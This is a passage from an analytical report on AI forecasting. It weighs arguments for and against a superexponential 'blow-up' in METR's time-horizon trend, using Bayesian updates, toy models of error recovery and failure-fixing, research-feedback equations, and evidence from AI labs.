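*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a less favourable comparison, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The 80% horizons in AI 2027 were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Lifland had expected such a gap and allowed for a factor of 20 by requiring a ten-year horizon on METR's suite in place of a six-month horizon on real work. Jurkovic's threshold was much lower and left little room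 for a gap.

A constant gap between horizons on METR's tasks and horizons on real work would raise the horizon needed without changing the curve. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or METR's chart implied, though four months is a short record. If the gap keeps widening, horizons on real work are doubling more slowly than horizons on METR's tasks, and METR's chart could bend even if the trend for the work in the forecast does not.

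## Arguments for and against a blow-up that do not rest on the fit

Several curves fit METR's time-horizon data about equally well, although only some reach infinity at a finite date. Forecasters who choose between them rely mostly on beliefs about how AI progress works.

### How little the data change a forecast

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster who sees new data should multiply the odds of one hypothesis against another by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. If the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

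Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance in the AI 2027 forecast. In the running example of 12 models over two years, a hyperbola with its singularity three years after the midpoint has a curvature of 0.69, and an exponential has a curvature of zero. The standard error of the estimated curvature is 0.97. The table shows how different curvature estimates would change the 45%, treating exponential growth as the only alternative.

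| Estimated curvature | Likelihood ratio | Probability of superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exactly what the exponential predicts) | 0.78 | 39% |
| 0.69 (exactly what the hyperbola predicts) | 1.29 | 51% |
| 1.66 (one standard error higher) | 2.6 | 68% |

Even an estimate that matches the hyperbola exactly adds only six percentage points. The same data would move a sceptic from 10% to 13% and a believer from 90% to 92%.

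The data change the forecast just as little. Going from 40 hours to ten working years takes nine doublings. Starting from the latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, they would take 32 months if growth is exponential, or 22 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the shape of the curve were the only uncertainty, the data would raise the chance of getting there within two years from 45% to 51%.

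In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Rein, a METR researcher, said it was "pretty sketchy" to fit broken lines to 10 or 15 points. He guessed, with low confidence, that the trend was still exponential and had moved to a four-month doubling time. METR's first version of the chart, from December 2024, already had a doubling time of about four months, but it covered only that year's models, and METR added the older ones later.

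### The infinite-horizon argument

The best-known theoretical argument for a blow-up is that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Model, argues that the horizon would be infinite because some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length.

A discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog includes a simple model of how this could happen. An AI starts a task ahead of a person because it knows more, but the person gains more from each further hour of work. The person overtakes after

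t = (a₀ − p₀)/(p − a) hours,

where a₀ and p₀ are the starting performance of the AI and the person, and a and p are their gains per hour. That crossing point is the AI's horizon. Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains 5 points an hour. If the AI gains 4 points an hour, its horizon is 10 hours. At 4.5 points it is 20 hours, at 4.9 it is 100, and at 5 the person never catches up.

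Whether this produces a singularity depends on how the gap p − a closes. If the gap starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.2 points a year, the horizon goes from 10 hours to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite in the fifth year. If the gap shrinks by 20% a year, the horizon goes from 10 hours to 12.5, 15.6, 19.5 and 24.4, which is exponential growth. The argument for a singularity therefore has to assume that AI will draw level with people by some date, and this assumption does not specify the date.

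A physicist who commented on the blog objected that no finite system can have an infinite horizon. Chess engines have kept improving at a steady rate long after passing the best human players, and their ratings are still finite. The physicist also doubted that performance rises in a straight line with time. More computing time usually brings diminishing gains, and then none.

The physicist also objects that an AI needs only a finite horizon to be superhuman. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software spends ten years on it in total, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. The forecasters replied that exponentials are more common in general, but that a superexponential is still the right choice for extending METR's trend to AI with general human-level ability.

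The physicist is right for many forecasts, because an exponential also reaches a ten-year horizon, 10 months after the 10% rule does in the calculation above. But ten years isn't a natural end point. METR measures tasks in working time, and companies take on projects in which 100 people do 200 years of work in two calendar years, so horizons far beyond one career would still be meaningful.

The argument also fits METR's chart less well than it seems to, because it works only if the people in the comparison would eventually finish a task of any length. METR's human testers failed most of the long tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon, as Claude Opus 4.5 nearly did.

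### Fewer new skills at each step

Each doubling of task length may also require fewer new skills than the one before, which is another reason to expect the trend to bend upward. Going from a one-minute task to a two-minute one may require a new skill. But someone who can run a one-month project can already plan, keep track of progress and correct mistakes, so a two-month project requires little more.

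Recovering from mistakes may be the most important of these skills. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake once every ten hours on average, and only the mistakes it fails to repair ruin the task. If it repairs half of them, its 50% horizon is 14 hours. Repairing 90% raises the horizon to 69 hours, repairing 99% to about 690, and repairing every mistake would make it infinite.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) argues that this has already happened for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. On these tasks, an AI can write its own tests and keep working until its program passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. The post estimates that the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years as of March 2026, about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. Its author had expected a gap of about four times.

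The estimate comes partly from the author's own trials. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, AI agents did the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of work, though the code was poor. They had an hour or two's worth of written guidance and occasional reminders to keep going. On an AI research task that people had already optimised heavily, the agents made the equivalent of a few days to a little over a week of progress.

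These results are good evidence that horizons depend heavily on how easily an AI can check its work. They are weaker evidence of superexponential growth, because Redwood Research estimated the horizon at roughly one date and did not publish a series. A trend line with the same slope as METR's that had always been 20 times higher, or 4.3 doublings, would give the same result in March 2026. The author infers the shape of the trend from the unexpectedly high level and from the error-recovery argument, so much of the case for superexponential growth is still theoretical.

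### Fixing the commonest failures first

Exponential growth also has a plausible mechanism. Developers usually fix a model's most frequent failures first. Failures that show up only in long tasks are rarer per hour of work, so developers leave them until later.

Suppose AI models have a long list of failure types, each 10% less frequent than the one before. Each release fixes the seven most common types that remain, which cuts the total failure rate by 52% (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If the horizon is inversely proportional to that rate, it grows 2.1-fold with each release, so regular releases produce exponential growth.

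On this account, progress can speed up if each fix covers more failures or takes less time. Reinforcement learning may have reduced the time by giving developers a systematic way to remove any failure that a computer can detect. That would steepen the trend once, but progress would keep accelerating only if something kept raising the rate of fixes.

The exponential also depends on the list never ending. The next table compares an endless list with one that stops after 70 types.

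| Release | Growth in horizon, endless list | Growth in horizon, 70 failure types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 7 | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 8 | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 9 | 2.1 times | 3.1 times |
| 10 | 2.1 times | infinite |

With 70 types of failure, the horizon becomes infinite at the tenth release, but the first seven releases look exponential. The growth at the eighth and ninth is still within the usual error of a single horizon estimate. Anyone who believes that failures will eventually run out can therefore accept all the data so far and still expect a singularity.

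A late bend can be just as invisible in a plot of horizons against date. Suppose horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until they reach one working year, and that from then on each doubling takes 30% less time than the last. Horizons would keep growing exponentially for another 20 months and become infinite 12 months after that. Redwood Research also expects doublings to get easier only "beyond some point", which it thinks comes later for work that is harder to check. If the bend starts beyond the measured range, the curve fits the data exactly as well as an exponential does. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so Lifland's 45% would stay at 45%.

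### When feedback makes growth hyperbolic

AI that helps with AI research could speed up further AI progress. This leads to a singularity only if the rate of progress rises more than proportionally with AI capability.

Economists often describe research with the equation

dA/dt = k·R^λ·A^(1 − φ),

where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

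If AI supplies the research effort, R rises with A. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by η%. Then R is proportional to A^η, and

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λη − φ).

This is the hyperbolic growth law from earlier in the report if λη is greater than φ. Growth is exponential if the two are equal and slower than exponential if λη is smaller. A singularity therefore occurs if and only if the ratio r = λη/φ exceeds 1, which means that each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the research effort available for the next round.

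In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this condition has to hold separately for efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research an AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The standard equation treats the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students could replace one of the world's best researchers.

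A self-sustaining explosion needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Efficiency gains alone would leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff: 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. The estimate for capability uses METR's horizons. Based on the distribution of lengths among METR's timed tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The estimated returns on capability are 3.45 after removing the part of horizon growth that came from larger training runs.

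Both numbers are above 1, but their 95% intervals include values below 1 (0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability). Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research.

The size of r also matters. The next table shows what the efficiency estimates would imply if researchers never duplicated work, human work no longer caused delays, and efficiency initially grew at its historical rate.

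| Returns on efficiency | Each doubling of efficiency takes | Singularity after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 133% more time than the last | never |
| 1.07 | 4% less time | 17 years |
| 2.52 | 34% less time | under 2 years |

Tadepalli's central estimate just meets the condition for hyperbolic growth, but the resulting curve would look exponential for years. In the calibration, software improvements raise time horizons about as fast as they raise efficiency, so each doubling of the time horizon, like each doubling of efficiency, would take about 4% less time than the one before, compared with the 10% that AI 2027 assumed for time horizons.

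Measuring time horizons more precisely would hardly help to settle whether the condition holds. In the simulations, knowing the exact growth rate of horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of it. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

### What could cancel the feedback

Tadepalli's model leaves out training new models and running experiments, two uses of computing power that could limit an explosion. Rein makes the same point about labour in general. If research needs labour, computing power and data together, a company could have thousands of times more AI researchers and still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

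The AI Futures Project's forecasters include this limit in their model. As AI takes over coding, further improvements in coding matter less because research is limited by the computing power available for experiments. Without more computing power, doublings can then get shorter only if AI's ability to choose and interpret experiments, which the forecasters call research taste, improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some of their simulations, AI goes from fully automating research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration dies out until more computing power becomes available.

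Redwood Research also doubts AI's research taste. It finds that AI judgement is improving more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks, and that most AI research either needs expensive tests or depends on judgement. Very long time horizons on easily checked software tasks would therefore speed up research moderately before something else held it back. Even so, the Redwood author nearly doubled their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to just under 30%.

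Slower growth in computing power could also hide feedback. Suppose half of all progress comes from more computing power and half from research. If growth in computing power halves while AI makes research 50% faster, the total rate of progress is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the same as before. METR's chart would show a straight line even though AI was speeding up research. The line would bend upward later if AI's help kept increasing and growth in computing power slowed no further.

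### What AI companies have seen

Companies can look for feedback directly by measuring their own research. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more bullish the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also links recursive self-improvement to faster releases. Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the Financial Times as the source of the remarks and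 says they were about the lab's stronger position among its competitors.

The two statements can both be true. AI could be responsible for much of the recent progress while other sources of progress slow down, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. More frequent releases don't prove acceleration either, since a lab that releases models twice as often, each with half the usual improvement, stays on the same trend line. The October finding is the better evidence because it addresses pace directly, whereas the interview is a general judgement from an executive with a product to promote.

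The main evidence for a blow-up comes from Anthropic, where METR attributes most of a roughly twofold speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is a reason to take continued feedback seriously, but a shortage of computing power might not be noticeable at twice the old pace and could still prevent a tenfold speed-up.

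### Which arguments predict a bend now

The feedback argument has the clearest implications for the present. Rein gave 40 hours as a rough time horizon at which handing work to AI might speed up research considerably, and the best models of November 2026 have reached it. Faster research should also speed up improvement in ECI and pretraining loss, because it helps with everything a company is trying to improve. If longer tasks were getting easier to learn, only the growth of time horizons would have to accelerate. Anthropic's AECI and loss have both improved faster, as expected if feedback is at work, but Google found no acceleration, and larger training runs or a late expansion of reinforcement learning could explain some of the acceleration at other companies.

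The fewer-new-skills argument implies that the trend should be bending upward now only if doublings have already begun to get easier. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to about 2.6 months after three more doublings, which would take just under ten months. A handful of new models could not establish such a change. If doublings start getting easier only at longer time horizons, the argument implies nothing about the data so far.

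The steady failure-fixing explanation predicts a straight line as long as developers work at the same rate, so repeated speed-ups would count against it. The infinite-horizon argument is compatible with any set of finite horizons, including a slowdown, because it doesn't specify when AI will outperform people at tasks of every length. It can justify giving some probability to an eventual singularity, but not dating it to 2027 rather than 2047.
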